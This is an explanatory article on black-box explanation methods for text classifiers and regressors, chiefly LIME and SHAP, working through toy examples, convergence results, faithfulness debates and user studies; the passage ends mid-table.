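# Black-box explanation toolkits for text classifiers and regressors: how they work and what they miss

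## What it means to treat a text model as a function

A black-box explanation toolkit is a software package for understanding or testing a machine-learning model without looking inside it. The basic procedure for a text model is to send it a text, record the output, change a few words, send the new version and summarise how the outputs differ. People use these toolkits to find out which words led a spam filter to flag a message, or whether a student's name affects an essay-grading model's scores. The main appeal of this approach is that it works on any model that can be queried. A recurring concern is that a clear account of how a model's outputs change when texts are altered may not match how the model produces those outputs.

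### Classifiers, regressors and tokens

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the usual examples of deciding whether a review is positive or negative (sentiment analysis), whether an email is spam, what language a text is in, and who wrote it. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled, and many return a probability for every category as well as the predicted category.

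The textbook's worked example shows where such a probability comes from. A short film review becomes six numbers: three words from a list of positive words, two from a list of negative words, a 1 because "no" occurs, three first- or second-person pronouns, a 0 because there is no exclamation mark, and 4.19, the logarithm of the review's length. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

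z = (2.5 × 3) − (5.0 × 2) − (1.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) + (2.0 × 0) + (0.7 × 4.19) + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts this total to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. Since 0.70 is above the threshold of 0.5, the label is "positive". A text regressor returns a number on whatever scale its makers chose, such as a grade for an essay or a quality score for an answer, without applying a threshold or assigning a category.

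Recent models mostly learn their own features instead of relying on hand-picked ones like these, and they start from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, give two reasons for not using whole words. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so it is unclear where one word ends. Second, new words keep appearing however much text one collects, so a model with a fixed list of words would keep encountering words that aren't on it. Pieces of words can be combined to cover these new words. The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and does all its arithmetic on embeddings.

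People can't understand an explanation written in embeddings, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the popular tool LIME, separates the representation the model uses from the one the explanation uses. For text, the explanation uses a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. These words may only roughly match the model's own tokens. By default, LIME splits text at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so the negation "don't" becomes two separate words, "don" and "t".

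### The whole pipeline as one callable

Raw text usually passes through several programs before the model outputs a number. In ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for an open-source explanation library, the first step counts words and word pairs, the second compresses the counts into 100 numbers, and the third, a support vector machine, turns those into probabilities for four discussion topics. The compression makes it hard to trace a probability back to particular words. The tutorial therefore wraps all three steps in one function, and the explanation tool uses only that function. Given a post about kidney stones, the function returns a probability of 0.995 for "medicine".

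Programmers call such a function a callable, and a tool can run it without access to its internals. According to LIME's documentation, the function must accept a list of *d* strings and return an array with *d* rows and *k* columns, where *k* is the number of categories and each row holds one text's probabilities. A regressor only needs to return one score per text. The input is a list because explaining one prediction can take thousands of queries (LIME and ELI5 both default to 5,000 altered texts), and models process texts much faster in batches.

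Other toolkits use nearly the same arrangement. Salesforce's *LIME for text classification* requires a prediction function that returns class probabilities. In DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, the model can be either a function or a file in ONNX, a common format for storing models.

Everything inside the wrapper counts as "the model". If a preprocessing step lowercases the text, capitalization will have no effect on the output, and queries alone cannot reveal whether that step or the neural network is responsible. Treating the whole pipeline as one function is useful for learning how the deployed system behaves, but it makes faults in the network harder to isolate and repair.

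### A toy classifier

A toy classifier with a vocabulary of only two words can show why such a function is hard to explain. It predicts whether a text is positive.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not bad | 0.7 |

Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, but adding it after "not" raises the probability by 0.3. The effect of "not" also depends on the other word. It lowers the probability by 0.1 on its own and raises it by 0.6 when "bad" is present. If the words acted independently, their separate effects would add up, and "not bad" would score 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 instead of 0.7.

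How much the word "bad" contributed to a prediction depends on the text chosen for comparison. This problem comes up often because of negation. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) illustrate one type of explanation with the sentence "The movie is not that bad", where removing "not" changes the sentiment from positive to negative.

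### Levels of access

How much a tool can reveal about a model depends on which outputs the model's owner makes available. In the most restricted case, this is only the label. If "positive" means a probability above 0.5, the toy classifier returns "negative" for the empty text, "not" and "bad", and "positive" for "not bad", so the large difference between 0.5 and 0.1 is lost. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues accepts a yes-or-no output in place of a probability, but each query then provides far less information.

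At the next level of access, the tool gets scores, meaning a classifier's probabilities or a regressor's numerical output. Scores reveal small shifts even when the label doesn't change. The level above that provides gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each of the model's input numbers changed slightly. One calculation covers all those numbers, whereas score access would need many queries. A word can't be changed slightly, so for text the gradient describes the embeddings, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. The highest level provides the full weights, which let an investigator inspect every intermediate calculation or retrain the model.

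These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but writers draw the lines in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, querying the system and analysing the outputs, and it classes sampling probabilities as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does much the same. That makes sense for a model whose output is text, but a classifier's output usually is its probabilities. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which describes IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360, accordingly calls an explanation method black-box if it generally needs only the prediction function, and white-box if it needs the model's internals. For classifiers and regressors, then, black-box access includes both labels and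 scores.

### Why people work from outside

People who want to explain a model often have no choice but to treat it as a function. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that a company deploying another firm's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights or training data. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident may have only inputs and outputs. Trade secrecy can matter a great deal. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high risk twice as often as white people.

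Sometimes access to the weights would not help much. Arya and colleagues describe a bank that decides on loans with a mixture of learned models and business rules. Hand-written rules have no gradient, so a gradient-based method built for neural networks would fail on them, while a method that only calls the function can still work.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short position paper, makes the general case for model-agnostic methods, which assume nothing about the kind of model they explain. The paper cites earlier work on the idea from 1996 and 2010. Ribeiro and colleagues were arguing against the prevailing advice to use only models simple enough to read, such as short lists of rules. They thought this advice was hopeless for sentiment because the vocabulary is too large and words interact too much. They proposed letting the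 model be as complicated as it needs to be and explaining it separately. The explanation then keeps the same form when someone replaces the model, and very different models can be compared. They demonstrated this on the sentence "This is not bad." with two classifiers, one that weighed single words and one neural network that used embeddings of whole sentences. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights.

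They also conceded that explanations of individual predictions may contradict one another, and that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion about audits. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because a response to a query is evidence about the system itself, the same test works on different models, and repeating it takes few resources. But queries cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

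All of this assumes that the investigator can send the model any text they like. Tools that work by altering texts cannot run when only a fixed set of past decisions is available. Guidotti and colleagues noted that this sometimes happens, but left the case aside because too little research on it existed.

### Perturbations and surrogates

A perturbation is an altered copy of a text. The tool may delete words, replace them with a placeholder, or swap in other words. ELI5's tutorial removes words by hand to check whether its explanation is a "nice-looking lie". Removing "kidney", "stones", "medication" and three other strings from the medical post cuts the probability of "medicine" from 0.995 to 0.376, so those words did affect the prediction. But the most probable topic is now Christianity, at 0.414, which a reader would not guess from the remaining text. A text with many words missing is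 unlike the training data, and this may partly explain the model's answer.

The toy classifier has only four possible texts, so we can query them all. Deleting words from a text of 20 different words gives 2²⁰ versions, slightly over a million. Tools therefore try a sample, and many fit a surrogate model to the results. A surrogate is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that imitates the complicated one. Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" for how well it does this. They measure fidelity like accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones, so a surrogate that matches every answer, including the mistakes, gets a perfect score.

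Most surrogates approximate the model only near one text, so they give a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse. In the toy classifier, "bad" counts against the text "bad" but can count in favour of "not bad", and both local explanations are correct.

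### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Evaluating these tools depends on that distinction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

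Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not explain its predictions.

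ELI5's tutorial gives a real example of the milder kind. Its authors trained a classifier on fragments of four or five characters, then explained it by deleting whole words. The explanation looked sensible, and the surrogate agreed with the classifier on about 92% of the altered texts, with those closest to the original weighted most heavily. Yet the classifier did not work on words at all, which the authors knew because they had built it. They warn that when a tool's assumptions are wrong, its fidelity score can be high simply because the altered texts were too similar.

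Even with better sampling, a tool that uses only the callable cannot distinguish between models that return the same outputs. Suppose one programmer stores the toy classifier's four values in a lookup table and another trains a neural network that returns the same four values. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is false for the table and the network. Queries can directly support a claim about the function, but a claim about the mechanism behind it needs further argument.

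An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which texts, rather than dismissing explanation as pointless. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or models.

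## LIME: explaining a prediction by deleting words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random sets of words from a text and fits a surrogate, by default a weighted sum, to the model's outputs. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's lasting popularity to its speed and its ability to work on any model, even though repeated runs can give different explanations. The method is simple enough that researchers have proved what its weights converge to, so for some models we can compare the explanation with what the model does.

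### The default algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the original library does by default. For a text with *d* distinct words, the steps are:

1. Draw a whole number *s* from 1 to *d*, with every value equally likely.
2. Pick *s* of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times and the draw includes it, all ten go.
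3. Record which words remain as a row *z* of *d* ones and zeros.
4. Send the altered text to the model and record the output *y*, which is one category's probability or a regressor's score.
5. Repeat until there are *n* altered texts (5,000 by default).
6. Weight each altered text by its closeness to the original.
7. Fit a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the outputs, and report the words with the largest coefficients (ten by default).

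Closeness here means cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. The original text's row is all ones, so the distance *D* depends only on the share of distinct words that LIME deleted:

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

The weight π then falls as the distance grows:

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly a text's weight falls as it loses words. The default is 0.25, which the library writes as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100. At that setting, a text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. LIME's "local" neighbourhood is therefore quite large, since altered texts have lost about half their distinct words on average and such texts still get substantial weight.

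The last step is a weighted ridge regression. It finds the intercept β₀ and the word coefficients β that minimise

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here β·zᵢ is the sum of the coefficients of the words that remain in altered text *i*, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The second term penalizes large coefficients, but λ is 1 by default. With 5,000 altered texts and a few dozen distinct words, the first term is so much larger that the penalty hardly matters. The same formula works for regressors, since it treats a classifier's probability as an ordinary number.

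Some of these choices are easy to change. A user can treat each occurrence of a word separately, so that a word may matter the first time it appears and not the second, though LIME's documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the library adds them to the regression one at a time. If the user asks for more, it first fits the regression to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights.

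Other toolkits use the name LIME for somewhat different procedures. According to ELI5's *LIME* page, its version uses another classifier to imitate a classifier's probabilities, while the original library uses a regression. ELI5 also includes pairs of neighbouring words by default and uses cosine similarity directly as the weight for each altered text. Interpreto, a newer library, defaults to 100 altered texts instead of 5,000. Two toolkits can therefore give different "LIME weights" for the same model and text, so reported weights are hard to interpret without the settings.

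### Working through the toy classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section has only four possible texts, so we can skip the sampling and fit the weighted sum to all of them, counting each equally. In this balanced case, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

- "not": (0.4 + 0.7)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = +0.25
- "bad": (0.1 + 0.7)/2 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = −0.05

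The intercept is 0.325. The surrogate, then, starts at 0.325, adds 0.25 if "not" is present and subtracts 0.05 if "bad" is present.

| Text | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 | +0.175 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| not bad | 0.7 | 0.525 | +0.175 |

The surrogate misses every value by 0.175, and no other choice of coefficients has a smaller total squared error. It misses because a weighted sum gives each word one fixed effect, whatever the other words are. The coefficient for "bad" is −0.05, the average of its effect on its own (−0.4) and its effect after "not" (+0.3). A reader would conclude that "bad" barely matters, which is wrong for both texts that contain it.

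An extra term for the pair would fix this. The formula 0.5 − 0.1 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.7 × (both present) matches all four values exactly. But a text with 30 distinct words has 435 possible pairs, and an explanation with hundreds of terms would be hard to read. ELI5's neighbouring pairs are a compromise that would catch "not bad" but miss "not that bad".

LIME's default settings would give different numbers. For a two-word text, about half the random draws would produce the empty text, but its weight would be only exp(−8), or 0.0003, so the fit would depend almost entirely on the two one-word texts. The fit would still be a weighted sum, so it could not show that the words act together either.

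### What the weights converge to

Each run of LIME draws different texts, so its coefficients vary. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they settle down as the number of altered texts grows. The values they approach depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The general formula is complicated, but for a long text and a very wide bandwidth it reduces to approximately

βⱼ ≈ 3 × (average output when word *j* is present − the same average taken over all words)

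A word gets a high coefficient if the model's output tends to be higher when that word remains after the deletions than when a typical word does. This seems a reasonable definition of influence, and it gives the right answer in the simplest cases. For example, if a model returns 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0.

The limit is also linear in the model. If one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations, because each least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the recorded outputs. This is useful because many models are sums of simpler parts. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

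Linear text models provide a more realistic test. The analysis assumes that the model receives TF-IDF values, a standard way of turning text into numbers. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection as a whole. For a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of these values, Mardaoui and Garreau found that

LIME's weight for a word ≈ 1.36 × the model's coefficient × the word's TF-IDF value

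A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 would get a LIME weight of about 0.82, roughly 1.4 times its actual contribution of 0.6 to the output. The weight is too large because the TF-IDF values are scaled to a fixed total length, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones rise. This inflates every word's weight by roughly the same factor, so the ranking is still right.

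Their results for decision trees have the same problem as the toy classifier. One model returns 1 only if two particular words are both present. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, the formulas give each of these words a weight of 0.5. A second model, which adds 0.5 for each word separately, gets the same weights, even though it returns 0.5 when one of the words is missing and the first model returns 0.

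One experiment used a model that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, the same formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. Deleting only "about" from this review would not change the prediction, because "food" is enough for the model to return 1. The 0.2 comes from altered texts in which "food" is already gone. This may be what a user wants to know, but it doesn't measure the effect of deleting "about" alone.

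**How many samples are enough?** The proof comes with a bound on the number of altered texts needed, and the bound is enormous. For a model that returns probabilities, it guarantees with probability 1 − η that the coefficients are within ε of their limit if

n ≥ 2⁹ × 70⁴ × d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

For 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to roughly 10⁹⁶ queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. An infinitely wide bandwidth would remove the exponential factor but still leave about 2 × 10²⁶ queries.

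The bound is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Mardaoui and Garreau suspected this, and when they ran LIME 100 times on a review with the default settings, the results clustered around the predicted values. Using a longer review with 52 distinct words made no visible difference. But with only 50 altered texts, the weights varied greatly. The theorem shows that the weights converge but is little practical help in choosing a sample size, so the sensible check is to run LIME several times with different random seeds and see whether the top words change.

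**The bandwidth can reverse a word's sign.** Taking more samples does not help, because the bandwidth changes the values the weights converge to. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects. ELI5's documentation also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

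This can happen even when the calculation is correct. In the toy classifier, "bad" gets +0.3 if we look only at "not bad" and its two one-word deletions, but −0.05 if we count all four texts equally.

### Words that are not in the text

LIME only deletes words from the original text, so it can't show that adding a word would change the prediction. For the toy classifier's text "bad", it will never show that putting "not" in front changes the prediction to positive.

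This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how to change a decision or how someone might evade a filter. A spam filter may let through any message that contains a certain company name, but explanations of blocked messages without the name would not reveal this. The default settings also don't test the effects of word order or spelling. Deleting words leaves ungrammatical sentences, which *LIME-LLM* (2026) tries to avoid by using fluent variants.

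Ribeiro and colleagues recognised the general problem when they introduced LIME. Their example was a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, and no list of patches can show that the whole picture is brown. They also warned that when a model is highly non-linear even near the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered texts and showing the user the result.

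### Checking the fit

The original library does return such a measure, R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1. For the toy classifier above, R² is 0.35, which is too low to justify relying on the coefficients. The library also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which in the toy case is 0.525, compared with the model's 0.7.

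ELI5 checks its surrogate on altered texts that it did not use for fitting. It reports how often the surrogate and the model choose the same category, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the model's and is 0 for a perfect match. In ELI5's tutorial, the explanation of the kidney-stone post scores well on both, with 98.6% agreement and a divergence of 0.020.

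The tutorial then builds a model that word deletion should not be able to explain. This model predicts "medicine" if the post contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and "atheism" otherwise. The explanation correctly highlights "medication" but misses the rule about length. Agreement falls to 79% and the divergence rises to 0.33, which shows that something is wrong. Agreement rises to 100% when the surrogate is given an extra feature recording whether the length is odd or even. Choosing that feature required already knowing the rule, because a low score shows that the explanation is missing something but doesn't identify what.

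A good score is less informative than a bad one, because a wrong explanation can also score well. The explanation of the tutorial's character-fragment classifier looks sensible but is wrong, and its divergence is 0.020, the same as that of the successful explanation of the kidney-stone post.

Deleting single characters suits this classifier better, but it is slow. Agreement was only 56% with 5,000 altered texts. It reached 86% with 50,000, but explaining one post then took longer than training the classifier had. Changing at most three characters at a time raised agreement to 99.9%, but the divergence was 0.71, the worst in the tutorial. Nearly all the altered texts were still obviously about medicine, so a surrogate could agree with the model on the category and learn almost nothing about its probabilities.

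Deleting the words that an explanation highlights and running the model again is often a more useful test than either score. The tutorial fits a small decision tree as the surrogate, which uses only the words "kidney" and "pain". The tree predicts that the probability of "medicine" will drop to about 0.65 if both words are missing, but when they were deleted from the post, the model returned 0.894. The tree exaggerated the effect of losing just these two words because it had learned from texts that were missing many others as well. Its agreement score was still 98%. Anyone who plans to act on a LIME explanation can run the same test with one extra query.

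### Tests with people

Even an accurate list of word weights is of little use if people can't act on it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether they could, using a classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the test posts from the same newsgroups, but for bad reasons. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of 819 web pages per category.

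The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these accidental clues by hand. It was less accurate than the first on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation. They then chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants.

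People generally picked the better classifier, even though the worse one had higher test accuracy. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. They also did better when the researchers chose posts whose explanations covered many important words without repetition, rather than random posts.

In a second experiment, people improved the bad classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once with each person's deletions. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose even though no participant knew they existed. With the better method of choosing posts, people removed about 200 words along each path, and at least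 half of them agreed on 174 of those.

These are good results, but the task suited LIME well. The classifier relied on individual words that obviously have nothing to do with religion, and a list of words is ideal for showing that kind of fault. The second experiment also required retraining, so black-box access was enough to find the problem but not to fix it.

A harder test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They compared LIME with four other methods on two models, one that classifies sentences from film reviews and one that predicts from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

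Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a sentence and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output on an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions so that students could not succeed by simply judging the reviews themselves.

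Before seeing explanations, students predicted the text model's output correctly 62.7% of the time. LIME raised their accuracy by 0.99 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±9.6 points. On the tabular data, it raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.25 points. None of the five methods produced a significant gain on text. The study, with 2,166 responses across all conditions, was too small to rule out a useful effect of LIME on text, but it does show that a method's success on tabular data is not evidence that it will work on text.

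Students still gave LIME's explanations on text an average rating of 4.78 out of 7, the highest of the five methods. But there was no sign that they predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. This is a practical reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, in addition to Jacovi and Goldberg's theoretical one.

In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but changed its answer to negative when an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given five words weights below 0.04 and put almost everything, 0.91, into the intercept, because deleting words from the original had made little difference. These weights didn't help predict the effect of new words, and only 7 of 13 answers across the methods were correct.

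Later research gives little reason to think that explanations generally improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of data and explanation, so it doesn't measure the effect of LIME specifically. Guo and colleagues also proved that a perfectly rational person who has the text and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Such an explanation can help real people only because they fail to use all the information they have, so researchers need to show which failure it corrects.

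Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining a fake-review detector. One highlighted words, using a method that needs access to the model's internals, and the other was a written explanation from a language model. People found the written version easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive. But the researchers had designed it around the clues people use to spot fake reviews. They also measured only opinions, so the study does not show that the written explanations describe the detector more accurately.

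Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with several kinds of explanation, including LIME. Explanations produced small gains with three of the four language models, but the language models could do well without them. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the true label would have scored 0.5. They seemed to be classifying the texts themselves and often making the same mistakes as the model under study. A small gain in such a test may therefore mean that the explanation was poor, or just that the language model had little need for it.

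The size of the highlighted unit may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), one language model predicted another's answers to questions. Telling it which individual words had mattered most made almost no difference or made its predictions worse, while telling it which whole sentences had mattered most improved them more than any other attribution-based explanation. The paper suggests that single words often lack the context needed to predict what a model will do.

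## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the words

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares a model's output for the full text with its output when every word is missing, and divides the difference among the words. The shares add up to exactly that difference, whereas LIME's weights usually don't. The rule for dividing it is the Shapley value from game theory, which splits a payoff among players who earned it together. Researchers were already applying this rule to predictions before 2017. That year, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, and proposed Shapley values as the common standard.

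### Adding words back in every order

Suppose we remove every word from a text and put the words back one at a time, each in its original place. How much a word changes the model's output depends on which words are already there, so we repeat this for every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all these orders.

The toy classifier has only two words, so there are two orders:

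| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| "bad" first | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The two averages add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.7 for "not bad" and 0.5 for the empty text.

For a text of *n* words, let *v(S)* be the model's output when only the words in the set *S* are present, and let |*S*| be the number of words in *S*. The Shapley value of word *i* is

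φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out word *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*, and the second is the change in the prediction when word *i* is added to *S*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each word one fixed number, only this one has three properties:

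- **Local accuracy:** the words' values plus the output for the empty text equal the output for the full text.
- **Missingness:** a word that is not in the text gets a value of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other words, its value does not fall.

Local accuracy is convenient for regressors. If an essay scores 72 and the empty text scores 60, SHAP divides the 12-point difference among the words. Because of missingness, SHAP, like LIME, can't show whether adding a word would change the prediction.

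The theorem doesn't show that one number per word is enough to describe a model. The three properties also don't cover everything a user might want. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a proof that no attribution method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements all at once.

### Where SHAP and least squares differ

The values +0.25 and −0.05 equal the coefficients from the equally weighted least-squares fit in the previous section. They match because there are only two words. Each word's effect on the prediction can be measured with the other word present or absent, and both methods give these two measurements equal weight.

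With three words, the Shapley values and the least-squares coefficients can differ. Suppose a spam filter returns 1 if a message contains all of "claim", "your" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. A word changes the output only if it is added last, which happens in a third of the orders, so each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. The least-squares fit counts all four combinations of the other two words equally, and the word changes the output in only one of them, so each coefficient is 1/4. The fit's intercept is −1/4, so it predicts 0.5 for a message containing all three words, while the Shapley values add up to the filter's actual output of 1.

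With three words, the two methods' scores differ by the same amount for every word, so they rank the words the same way, but with four or more words the rankings can differ.

Like LIME's weights, Shapley values can't show that words act together, because a filter that added 1/3 for each word would get the same values.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words, so each extra word doubles the number of queries. *Exact explainer*, part of the documentation of the open-source SHAP library, describes a tool that evaluates every subset, which is practical only for very short texts.

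Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but without the penalty on large coefficients, and it gives a text with *k* of its *n* words left the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. In the toy classifier, this fixes the starting value at 0.5 and makes the two words' values add up to 0.2. Under these constraints, the best fit to the one-word texts again gives +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". The surrogate's prediction is off by 0.35 on each one-word text, whereas the equally weighted fit was off by 0.175 on all four texts.

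These weights follow a very different pattern from LIME's. For a 20-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.05 both to a version with one word missing and to a version with only one word left. LIME's default weights for these are 0.995 and 0.008. Kernel SHAP gives a version with ten words left a weight of only about 0.000001, although there are 184,756 such versions. SHAP explanations therefore depend heavily on how the model treats nearly empty texts, which it may never encounter in use.

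In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee tested the regression on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. The regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a small sample of orders did. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's weighting distributed the credit for non-linear effects quite differently from the Shapley weighting, so the choice of weights matters even when the two methods are otherwise the same.

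### Maskers and groups of words

In the SHAP library, a component called a masker hides words, separately from the calculation. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker splits a text with a tokenizer and replaces hidden tokens with a mask token, and it can optionally collapse mask tokens. By default it outputs a string, which any callable that accepts text can use. The units depend on the tokenizer, so SHAP may assign values to pieces of words where LIME would assign them to whole words.

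For text, the library offers a method called the partition explainer, which takes less computation. It arranges the tokens in a hierarchy, for example by joining neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into longer passages. It divides the credit between the largest groups first, then within each group, down to single tokens. The results are Owen values, which are like Shapley values except that they count only the orders in which each group stays together.

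Using a hierarchy changes the credit each word gets as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the hierarchy puts "claim" and "your" in one group and leaves "prize" on its own. Four of the six orders keep the group together, and "prize" comes last in two of those four, so it gets 1/2, while "claim" and "your" get 1/4 each. The spam filter treats the three words identically, so "prize" gets twice as much credit only because of how the hierarchy grouped the words.

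*Partition explainer*, an older SHAP tutorial, notes that the method often leaves credit with a whole group when queries are limited. It describes this as suitable for text, where it makes sense to credit a run of neighbouring words together, as with "not bad", whose two words mean little separately. With unlimited queries and the same hierarchy, all the library's model-agnostic explainers give the same answer.

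For a text of 20 different words, the costs are roughly:

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
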